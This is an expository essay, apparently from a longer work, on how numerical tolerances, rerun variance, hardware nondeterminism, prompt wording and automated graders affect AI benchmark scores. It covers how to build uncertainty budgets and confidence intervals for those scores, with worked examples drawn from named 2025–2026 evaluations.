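The 5% margin is a convention in chart question answering, where a model sees a picture of a chart and answers questions about it. *ChartAgent* (Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier papers that use it, from PlotQA in 2020 and ChartQA in 2022 to ChartGemma in 2025. It adopts the same margin on the grounds that nobody can read a value off a chart exactly and that a shared rule keeps benchmarks comparable. The first reason explains why graders need some tolerance and the second why later researchers kept the existing one, but neither explains why it should be 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

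Errors in reading a chart are absolute, so a relative tolerance fits them badly. Suppose an axis runs from 0 to 100 over a height of 400 pixels, so each pixel represents 0.25 units. A model that misplaces the top of a bar by two pixels is off by 0.5 units, however tall the bar is. For a bar of 80, the 5% margin is 4 units, or 16 pixels, and the answer easily passes. For a bar of 4, the margin is 0.2 units, less than one pixel, and the same error fails. A tolerance of 1% of the axis range would allow an error of four pixels in both cases.

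Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) use the same margin outside chart reading. In *SLEUTHBENCH*, they plant patterns in tables of data, ask models to find them, and accept numerical answers within 5%. For one question, the answer is the value at which a variable's effect on the outcome peaks. The grading program fits two smooth curves to the data and uses the average of their peaks as the reference. If the curves peaked at 40 and 46, the reference would be 43 and the margin 2.15, so an analyst who fitted either curve alone would be off by 3 and fail. The distance between the two peaks would be a better guide to the tolerance than a fixed percentage.

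### Years, temperatures and decibels

Five percent of 2010 is about 100 years. If a chart covers 1950 to 2010 and exports peaked in 2010, an answer of 1950 is only 3% off and passes, as does every other year on the axis. The rule Srishankar and colleagues describe applies to all numeric answers, with no exception for years.

Calendar years form an interval scale, whose zero is arbitrary, so a percentage margin is meaningless for them. If the chart labelled its years 0 to 10 instead of 2000 to 2010, the margin for the last year would shrink from about a century to six months. An exact match is the sensible rule for years, ranks and identification numbers. For counts below 20, a 5% margin is less than 1, so only the exact count passes, but from 20 upwards an answer that is off by one also passes.

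For temperatures, the size of a five percent margin depends on the unit. Five percent of 22 °C is 1.1 degrees, but 22 °C is also 295 kelvin, and five percent of that is almost 15 degrees. A grader that works in kelvin would accept anything from about 7 °C to 37 °C.

Engineers often express radio power in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an extra 10 decibels means ten times the power. Power in dBm is measured relative to one milliwatt and power in dBW relative to one watt, so 33 dBm and 3 dBW are the same power. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on wireless networking problems, where confusing the two units causes a thousandfold error in power. Its grader gives no credit for such mix-ups. Other numerical answers earn full credit within 1% of the reference, 0.9 within 5%, 0.7 within 10% and nothing beyond that.

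This works for bandwidths and data rates but not for decibels. Suppose the reference is 33 dBm and the model answers 34 dBm.

| Unit | Reference | Answer | Relative error | Credit under these tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dBm | 33 | 34 | 3% | 0.9 |
| dBW | 3 | 4 | 33% | 0 |
| Watts | 2.00 | 2.51 | 26% | 0 |

The two powers are the same in every row. An absolute tolerance in decibels would avoid the problem, because a one-decibel difference is always the same ratio of powers.

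### What other tolerances do to the scores

Srishankar and colleagues built ChartAgent, a system that gives OpenAI's GPT-4o tools for measuring chart images, and tested it on the ChartBench dataset. With the usual 5% tolerance, it beat the next-best system by 16 percentage points. They then regraded the answers at five other tolerances.

| Tolerance | ChartAgent | GPT-4o | Phi-3 Vision | DePlot | ChartAgent's lead over the next best |
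|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40.16 | 39.19 | 35.38 | 25.95 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 59.84 | 42.14 | 38.57 | 31.19 | 17.70 |
| 3% | 67.84 | 46.48 | 43.95 | 34.90 | 21.36 |
| 5% | 71.39 | 54.53 | 55.32 | 41.39 | 16.07 |
| 10% | 76.63 | 57.76 | 56.19 | 40.33 | 18.87 |
| 15% | 79.53 | 63.48 | 58.38 | 43.19 | 16.05 |

ChartAgent ranks first at every tolerance, and Srishankar and colleagues conclude that its advantage does not depend on the 5% rule. However, its lead almost disappears at 0.1%, as one would expect from a system that measures pixels. About 31% of its answers are off by more than 0.1% but no more than 5%.

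DePlot, one of the rival systems, scores lower at 10% than at 5%, which cannot happen if the same rule grades the same answers. The scores may come from two different sets of questions. At every tolerance except 5%, the scores of all ten rival systems correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,100. GPT-4o's 39.19%, for example, is 823 out of 2,100, and no whole number out of 3,800 rounds to it. The rivals' scores at 5%, and all of ChartAgent's, correspond to whole numbers out of 3,800. ChartBench has 42 subtypes of chart, and Srishankar and colleagues dropped four because of faulty data or answer keys. The smaller set may therefore be 50 questions from each of the 42 subtypes, and the larger one 100 from each of the remaining 38. If so, only the 5% row compares the systems on the same questions. ChartAgent probably does lead at most tolerances, given the size of the gaps, but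 the table can't show how its lead changes with the tolerance, and its one-point lead at 0.1% could easily be a deficit on the same questions.

Tong and colleagues compared their tiered scoring with a near-exact rule that accepts only answers within 0.1%.

| System | Tiered score | Within 0.1% | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pipeline with engineering tools | 84.64 | 79.05 | 5.59 |
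| AFlow | 73.29 | 66.61 | 6.68 |
| GPT-4o, commonest of five answers | 69.46 | 53.14 | 16.32 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 68.00 | 51.82 | 16.18 |
| ADAS | 62.32 | 52.07 | 10.25 |

AFlow and ADAS automatically design a sequence of steps for a model to follow. The reference pipeline, which Tong and colleagues built themselves, can run code and convert units, so most of its correct answers are exact. GPT-4o on its own often gives answers that are close but not exact, so the near-exact rule widens its gap to the reference pipeline from 16.6 to 27.2 points. Under the same rule, ADAS moves from almost six points behind GPT-4o to slightly ahead, although the paper's rank column still places GPT-4o above it.

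Part of these losses comes from removing partial credit. An answer that is 3% off earns 0.9 under the tiers and nothing under the near-exact rule, so the experiment changes both the tolerance and the credit for a near miss. Tong and colleagues argue that the tiers are more realistic because a network operator would not care about a 0.5% error in a data rate. That is a good reason to reject the 0.1% rule, but it doesn't show whether an 8% error deserves 0.7. They describe their thresholds as engineering heuristics and plan to test others.

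In the third case, changing the tolerance seems to have changed something else too. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A small language model, phi4-mini, judged most of the answers, with instructions to accept rounding within 1%. Pall then repeated the judging with a limit of 0.1% and with no allowance for rounding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked 2nd with no allowance, 4th at 0.1% and 7th at 1%.

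The published ranks exaggerate some of the movement because they count distinct scores instead of models. With no allowance for rounding, five models tie for second place and the next model is ranked third, although six models scored higher.

| Model | Published rank (exact, 0.1%, 1%) | Rank by number of models ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 2, 4, 7 | 2, 6, 7 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3, 5, 10 | 7, 7, 11 |
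| Gemma 3 4B | 7, 10, 11 | 12, 12, 12 |

Gemma 3 4B is last every time, yet its published rank falls by four places. Pall reports that seven of the twelve models move by four or more ranks, but only five do when each model is ranked by counting the models ahead of it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's drop is large under both methods. It amounts to 13 of 406 questions, and eight models are within three points of each other.

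The tolerance cannot explain that drop. An answer that matches exactly is also within 1%, so a looser rule cannot lower a score. Yet eleven of the twelve models scored lower at 1% than with no tolerance. Rewording one clause of the instructions must have changed phi4-mini's verdicts in other ways. Srishankar and colleagues avoid this risk by using GPT-4o only to put answers into a standard format and comparing them with ordinary code, which any grader of numerical answers can also do.

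### How a question magnifies small errors

A fixed percentage also doesn't account for how much error a competent solver would make on a particular question. Suppose someone rounds each input by at most 0.05% and then calculates 100 − 99. The inputs could become 100.05 and 98.9505, which would make the answer 1.0995 instead of 1, an error of almost 10%.

The condition number measures this magnification. For a calculation with one input *x* and result *f*(*x*), it is approximately

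condition number = (relative change in *f*) / (relative change in *x*)

for a very small change in *x*. The formula for sums from the GPU example also covers subtraction, and here it gives (100 + 99) / 1 = 199. Multiplying by the input error gives 199 × 0.05% = 9.95%. For 100 × 99, the same input errors change the result by only about 0.1%. A 5% tolerance would therefore fail a careful solver on the subtraction, while on the multiplication it would be 50 times wider than rounding requires.

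The condition number can vary greatly between questions of the same type. In nuclear medicine, a physicist may need to work out how long a radioactive sample has been decaying:

time = (half-life / ln 2) × ln(initial activity / current activity)

The condition number with respect to the ratio of the activities is 1 / ln(ratio). If the activity has fallen to a tenth, the ratio is 10 and the condition number is 0.43, so the percentage error in the time is smaller than the percentage error in the ratio. The condition number is 1.4 for a ratio of 2 and 10.5 for a ratio of 1.1. At a ratio of 1.1, a 0.1% error in the ratio becomes an error of about 1% in the time.

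### Deriving a tolerance by changing the inputs

An evaluator does not need to work out condition numbers by hand. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, measures the sensitivity of the questions directly. The benchmark tests whether language models can do the calculations of medical physicists, who turn a doctor's prescription into settings for a radiation machine. Programs generate the questions from ten templates, each with three levels of difficulty, and compute the reference answers. None of the professional protocols says how close a hand calculation must be to an exact answer, so Nusrat derived a tolerance, or band, for each template:

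1. Generate 300 questions at each level of difficulty.
2. Multiply every decimal input of a question by a random factor between 0.9995 and 1.0005, and recompute the answer. Do this 20 times and keep the largest relative change.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these changes over the 300 questions, so that the most sensitive 1% do not set the tolerance.
4. Add the largest error that rounding the final answer can cause. This is 0.5% if the question asks for three significant figures and 0.05% if it asks for four.
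5. Choose the narrowest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the total.

| Calculation | Change from inputs | Final rounding | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a treatment beam | 0.252% | 0.05% | 0.302% | 0.5% |
| Machine setting for one treatment | 0.310% | 0.50% | 0.810% | 1% |
| Shielding a treatment room | 0.081% | 0.50% | 0.581% | 1% |
| Radioactive decay | 0.817% | 0.50% | 1.317% | 2% |

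Decay gets the widest band of the four because its elapsed-time questions sometimes have a ratio of activities close to 1. For most of the other templates, the final rounding contributes more error than the inputs, so asking for four significant figures would be an easy way to tighten the grading. With a rounding error of 0.05%, the same procedure would give bands of 0.5% for the machine setting, 0.2% for shielding and 1% for decay.

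Nusrat's choices of 0.05% and the five permitted bands are arbitrary, and one band per template is still too wide for the less sensitive questions. A more basic weakness is that models receive the same inputs as the reference program, so a solver that copies them correctly has no input error. The changes to the inputs stand in for rounding during the calculation, which the procedure does not test. Nusrat tested such rounding separately for a template in which solvers first calculate distances from a radioactive source. Rounding those distances changed the dose by up to 1.0%, so Nusrat widened that template's band from 1% to 2%.

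Even so, each band has a stated reason that others can check, and all of them are well below 5%. The intensity of radiation falls with the square of the distance from its source, and some of the machine-setting questions require a correction for this. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers to 19 of 20 such questions matched the result of leaving the correction out. This omission makes the setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high, depending on beam energy. A 1% band always excludes the error, but a 5% band would accept it for some beams, and those patients would get at least 3% too much radiation.

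### Mistakes that still pass

Nusrat also listed 97 mistakes that a physicist might make and calculated how often each would put the answer outside the band. When a mistake's typical effect was at least twice the band, the grader rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers, depending on the mistake. When the typical effect was smaller than the band, the grader rejected at most 48%.

| Mistake, in the most difficult questions | Share rejected |
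|---|---|
| Leaving out the distance correction for the machine setting | 100% |
| Using the ionisation formula for a continuous beam when the beam is pulsed | 44% |
| Reading minutes as decimal hours in a decay calculation | 9% |
| Taking a beam-quality factor from the nearest row of a table instead of interpolating | 2% |
| Leaving out the correction for the polarity of the radiation detector | 0% |
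| Leaving out the correction for the instrument that reads the detector | 0% |

The last two corrections are always so close to 1 that omitting either changes the result by less than 0.5%. Either omission breaks the calibration protocol, and in a clinic a calibration error affects every patient treated with the beam. Two larger mistakes can also cancel each other out, as happened in some of GPT-6 Luna's calibration answers. A narrower margin would catch more of these mistakes, but it would also fail some solvers who had only rounded. A grader has to check the steps as well as the final number to find out whether a model followed the protocol.

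A constant guess can also score well if the correct answers vary little. On the hardest calibration questions, they are so similar that a program could score 29% by always giving the same number, even with a margin of only 0.5%. A model that scores 30% on these questions may therefore have no skill at the task. Evaluators can check for this by finding the constant answer that scores best, just as they can test a GPU grader with a program that returns only zeros.

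### When valid methods give different answers

Perturbing the inputs shows how far rounding can move an answer, but competent people may also get different answers because they use different methods. Nusrat found such a case in the shielding questions after running the tests. When two sources of radiation need barriers of similar thickness, designers take the thicker barrier and add an extra layer. The benchmark's questions based that layer on whichever source needed the thicker barrier, whereas the professional guidance bases it on the more penetrating radiation. In two published examples, the resulting barriers differ by 1.3%, just over the 1% band. The questions also didn't specify how often the machine points in each direction. The guidance allows different assumptions about this, which can make the barrier up to 28% thinner.

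The grader marked nine answers from the four best models wrong, and four of those followed the guidance on one of these two points. A 2% band would have accepted the 1.3% difference, but no useful band could accept a 28% difference. Nusrat's solution for the next version is to specify the method in the question, so that only one answer is correct.

Specifying the method does not suit every field, because choosing one can be part of the skill being tested. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on analysing data about which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. Biologists can process such data in several defensible ways, so the 146 problems mostly require results that hold across those methods. For example, an agent might have to identify which of two groups of cells stands out more along the main direction of variation in the data, rather than give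 the groups' exact coordinates.

Some choices in that field have a wide range of reasonable values. Analysts discard cells in which they detect too few genes, and for some of these technologies Workman and colleagues consider any cutoff from 5 to 20 reasonable. Claude Opus 4.5 typically used 10, while most of the other models used 200, which is customary in a different type of experiment. If a question asked for the cutoff, with 10 as the reference and a 5% margin, only 10 would pass. An expert's range of 5 to 20 would accept every reasonable cutoff and still reject 200.

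Looking up a published figure needs no margin for measurement error, because there is only one right answer. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) contains 133 questions on almost a century of US Treasury bulletins and is designed for strict correctness, as financial work requires. The Treasury often revised its statistics in later bulletins. If it first reported 412 million dollars and later corrected this to 420 million, an agent that found only the first figure would be 1.9% off, and a 5% margin would accept its answer even though it came from an outdated bulletin.

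## How much a benchmark score moves when the model has not changed

A benchmark score can change between evaluations of an unchanged model, even after a grader has settled which answers count as correct. Another evaluator might choose different questions or get different answers to the same ones. GPU rounding, the memory available to the model, the wording of the prompt and the automated grader can also change the score. An uncertainty budget needs the size of each of these effects, and researchers have measured most of them since 2025.

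### Ten runs of the same agent

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

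Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models as agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps. Each model was tested with two sets of supporting software and at two temperatures. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Even at temperature zero, the scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points.

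The standard deviation is a better entry in an error budget than the gap between the best and worst scores, because that gap grows with the number of runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the average gap is about 1.7 points over two runs and 4.6 over ten.

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure how many tasks a model solves at least once and how many it solves every time. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The at-least-once figure suits a user who can check each attempt and discard the failures, while the every-time figure suits a user who has to rely on all of them.

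### Rounding errors and memory limits

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order, depending on how many prompts it processes together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model in bf16, the standard deviation of the score across the set-ups was 9.15 points (about three problems) on AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 problems, and 1.04 points (about five problems) on MATH500, which has 500. In single precision (fp32), the standard deviations were 0 and 0.12 points.

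The larger figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups must be wider. A reader could easily mistake the figure for that gap, because the paper's abstract describes it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy".

Tiny rounding errors have large effects because the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. It therefore chose different words, and everything it wrote afterwards could differ too. For the same reasoning model, over 90% of MATH500 responses diverged at some point in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

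Single precision (fp32) roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues' method stores the model in bf16 but calculates in fp32, which gives nearly the same stability with 34% less memory than using fp32 throughout. Calculating in fp32 makes a score reproducible, but not necessarily a better estimate of what the model can do. When a model picks tokens at random, rounding mainly changes which random answer it gives, so the variation between runs already includes most of this effect.

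An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose maintainers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Engineers ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, and it scored 6 points higher with no limit than with a strict limit at the recommended amount. Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score did not change significantly. Beyond that, crashes fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

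The effect is systematic, so averaging reruns on the same computer does not remove it. As with the steel bar whose length depends on temperature, the evaluator has to state the conditions as part of what the score measures. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method when they set the time and memory limits for version 4.0.

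### Prompt wording and automated graders

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from the model's developer for its mathematics tests. The prompt asks for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence rating. Scores were "5-10% lower" without it. That could mean percent or percentage points, which are almost the same for scores close to 100%.

The effect of a change of wording varies, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) made the same configuration change to three deployments of a system that identifies what a user wants. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one, fell by 3.4 in another and did not change in the third. The average effect was only 0.4 points, but the standard deviation was 4.0, which is a very rough guide to the uncertainty because it comes from just three values.

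The grader is often another language model. Grynets and colleagues found that one such grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. If that is the chance that two gradings of an answer disagree, and changes in either direction are equally likely and unrelated, the effect on a 400-question score is

√(0.162 / 400) / √2 = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The first square root gives the typical difference between two gradings of the whole test, and dividing it by √2 gives the typical variation in a single grading.

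In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) used a model as a grader to rank ten candidate solutions. They decided in advance that rankings from identical requests sent a day apart had to agree at a rate of 0.99. The rate was 0.78, so they abandoned the study that needed the grader. In a later test, agreement was 0.805 for repeats on the same day and 0.800 across days, so the delay was not the cause. Median agreement at four commercial providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. On the researchers' own server, heavy traffic raised disagreement 8.4-fold, even though the software was designed to make results independent of batch size. The task was close to a worst case, since the candidates were nearly tied and swapping any two of them changes a ranking. A grader that only has to recognise clearly right or wrong answers should be steadier.

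Together, these sources of variation can exceed the usual standard error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that include prompt wording and the choice of grader. In two applications, the fuller standard errors were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as the ordinary ones.

### Adding up the budget

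Suppose a model scores 80% on 345 questions, and the evaluator has estimated four sources of uncertainty. The figures are invented.

| Source | Standard uncertainty in points | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Repeated sampling, including rounding errors | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Prompt wording | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Automated grader | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Combined | √7.89 = 2.8 | 7.89 |

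A 95% interval around the 80% score extends about 5.5 points either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%. It doesn't include variation from the computing set-up, because the evaluator has fixed and reported that set-up.

The usual standard error formula for a single run already covers the first two rows. For 345 questions it gives 2.15 points, which is √(2.0² + 0.8²). An evaluator who adds the variation between runs to this standard error counts that variation twice.

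Adding the squares assumes that the four sources are independent, which they might not be. If one wording of the prompt produces longer answers, and the grader gives long answers higher scores, both effects move the score in the same direction. In the extreme case they add directly, to 2.5 points, and the total becomes √(4.00 + 0.64 + 6.25) = 3.3.

An evaluator can also use the budget to decide what to do next. Running the benchmark four times with the same prompt reduces only the sampling term, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the total falls from 2.8 to 2.7. Using a different wording for each of the four runs requires no extra runs and also halves the prompt term, so the total falls to 2.4.

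Adding questions reduces only some of the terms. With 25 times as many questions, the first two rows together shrink from 2.15 points to 0.43, but the prompt and grader terms may not change. An interval that ignores those two terms becomes five times narrower but is still off-centre. In this example, the chance that a nominal 95% interval contains the true value falls from 87% to 35%. Messing also found that the ordinary intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

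### Why reruns cannot replace questions

The random part of a score's uncertainty depends on the number of questions *N* and the number of runs *R*:

variance of the score = (*B* + *W* / *R*) / *N*

*B* measures how much the model's chance of success varies from one question to another. *W* measures how unpredictable a single attempt at a question is, on average. More runs shrink only *W* / *R*, so *B* / *N* remains no matter how many runs there are.

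Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated both terms for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems, so the reruns added little information. For the median model, *B* made up 74% of the variance of a single attempt. A model with that share and a score of 50% would have the following standard errors.

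| Analysis of the 99 problems | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| One run, for problems like these | 5.0 |
| Five runs, for problems like these | 4.5 |
| Unlimited runs, for problems like these | 4.3 |
| Five runs, for these 99 problems only | 1.1 |
| Five runs, treated as 495 independent attempts | 2.2 |

The value in the last row is a common mistake. It is half the correct size for new problems and twice the correct size for the existing ones. Anthropic's article may make the same mistake when it says that simple confidence intervals on agent benchmarks span 1 to 2 points. For a score near 50%, an interval that narrow needs thousands of independent attempts, and Terminal-Bench had fewer than 100 tasks.

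Unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study and by at most 23% for any model. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and reruns help more when answers are less predictable. The agent that averaged 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The single-run formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which covers both the choice of questions and sampling. Subtracting the variances leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of questions, so unlimited reruns would narrow the agent's interval by about 29%.

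Cost matters too, because someone has to write and check every new question. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a new question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model response, and five runs are the best choice when it costs about 88 times as much. Even two or three runs help estimate *B* and *W*, which a single run cannot separate.

The evaluator should keep the result for each question as well as the total score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 questions and estimated the variance between runs, once from the results for each question and once from the five total scores. The estimate from the results for each question was more stable, with a variance about 500 times smaller.

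### Comparing two models on the same questions

A hard set of questions lowers the scores of most models, so much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions cancels when two models take the same test. In general,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Suppose A answers 320 of 400 questions correctly and B answers 300, a difference of 5 points. If they had taken different tests of 400 questions each, the covariance would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points. The 95% interval would run from −0.8 to 10.8, so B might be the better model. Now suppose they took the same test, and A alone was right on 40 questions and B alone on 20. The standard error falls to 1.9 points and the interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8, which excludes zero.

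The two models' separate intervals are 76.1% to 83.9% and 70.8% to 79.2%. They overlap, so a reader who judged by overlapping error bars would miss the difference.

Wang measured the benefit of pairing using millions of individual results. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of typical models near 50% accuracy needs a difference of 11 points before the 95% interval excludes zero. Either pairing or averaging many answers to each question alone reduces this to 8 points. Using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

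Reruns are therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, and most of the remaining variation usually comes from randomness in the answers. Wang's data cover only tests of correctness, and the analysis does not account for groups of related questions. Even with pairing, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

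Pairing cancels the effect of a prompt or grader only if it shifts both models' scores equally. Grynets and colleagues' configuration change helped one deployment and harmed another, so pairing would not cancel an effect like this.

### Disagreements about intervals

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies much of this standard statistics to language model evaluation. It gives formulas for single scores, paired comparisons and clustered questions, and recommends reporting standard errors and differences between models.

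Questions form a cluster when their results are correlated, as with several questions about one passage. If a benchmark has 40 passages with ten questions each, and the correlation between two results from the same passage is 0.3, the variance of the score is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be for independent questions. A standard error of 2.0 points becomes 3.8, as if the test had 108 independent questions instead of 400. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites Miller as reporting clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the simple ones. Paraphrases of a question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, to see how much the result varies.

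Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time, one and a half times the intended 5%.

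Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. A Bayesian analysis uses the data to update a prior, a distribution of values that seem plausible beforehand. For 320 correct answers out of 400, the Wilson interval is only about 0.3 points lower at each end than the usual one. For 18 out of 20, the usual interval runs from 76.9% to an impossible 103.1%, while the Wilson interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%.

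The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. They argue for the alternatives even on large tests, where the usual formula may be good enough, because the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse there. This is convincing for a single score, but for small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage in their simulation, and it takes more work.

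*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that models a whole set of evaluations at once. It groups questions into topics and topics into larger domains, so the estimate for a topic with few questions also uses results from other topics. Suppose a model gets 70% overall but answers all five chemistry questions correctly. If the statistical model gives the overall score the weight of ten questions, the chemistry estimate is (7 + 5) / (10 + 5) = 80%, not 100%. Sharing information this way usually improves estimates from fewer than 20 results, but the estimate will be too low for a model that is exceptional at chemistry.

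A more basic disagreement is about what the score should estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

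The NIST report also tests generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, these often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though they require more assumptions. Evaluators can also use them to tell whether they need more questions or more runs. According to NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of penguins and a task about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, results varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Adding questions would therefore help most on the penguin task, while reruns would help more on the fallacy task.

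Statisticians have used such models for decades, and the talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* calls Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". The simpler formulas still have the advantage that readers can check them with a calculator.

No method can make a benchmark a random sample. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems from one website, and they acknowledge that treating these as a random sample of similar problems is an idealisation. The narrower claim about accuracy on the benchmark itself doesn't need this assumption, but few readers care about those 99 problems in particular.

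### A perfect score on 30 questions

In July 2026, CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored "100.0 ± 0.0" on OTIS-AIME 2025, a test of 30 mathematics problems. The figure after the ± sign is a standard error, and the usual formula for it gives zero whenever a model makes no mistakes.

A model with a true success rate of 90% has a 4.2% chance (0.9³⁰) of answering all 30 of 30 independent questions correctly. That is unlikely but possible, so a perfect score on 30 questions cannot rule out a true rate of about 90%.

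The rule of three gives this limit without a computer. If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 / *n*. The rule comes from asking which failure rate *f* would produce no failures 5% of the time:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = −3.0. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3 / *n*. For 30 questions, the limit is about 10%.

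| Method | Lower limit on the success rate after 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% |
| Rule of three | 90.0% |
| Exact one-sided 95% limit | 90.5% |
| Bayesian 95% interval with a uniform prior | 88.8% |
| Wilson 95% interval | 88.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) 95% interval | 88.4% |

The last three are slightly lower because a two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. The five other methods differ much less from one another than from the usual formula.

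CAISI probably ran the test more than once, though its report does not state the number of runs. Its scores for other models, 97.1 ± 1.2, 98.6 ± 0.8 and 99.5 ± 0.5, match 6, 3 and 1 failures in 210 attempts, or seven runs of the 30 problems. If GPT-5.5 also made 210 attempts without a failure, the rule of three limits its average failure rate on these 30 problems to 3 / 210, or 1.4%, which supports a benchmark accuracy of at least 98.6%. Seven correct answers to one problem are little evidence about a different one, so for similar problems the sample size is still 30. The limit is then about 10%, which supports a generalized accuracy of only about 90% or more. Five months earlier, CAISI had published the NIST report that distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy.

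The small standard errors of the other models have the same weakness. GLM-5.2's three apparent failures in 210 attempts could all have been on one of the thirty problems, and replacing that problem might have given it the same score as GPT-5.5.

### Precise intervals around the wrong test

One objection is that a careful interval gives false authority to a test that does not measure what people think it does. CAISI's results, for example, include two software engineering benchmarks, with standard errors after the ± sign.

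| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | Opus ahead by 6.1 | 2.3 |
| PortBench | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | GPT ahead by 17.3 | 4.8 |

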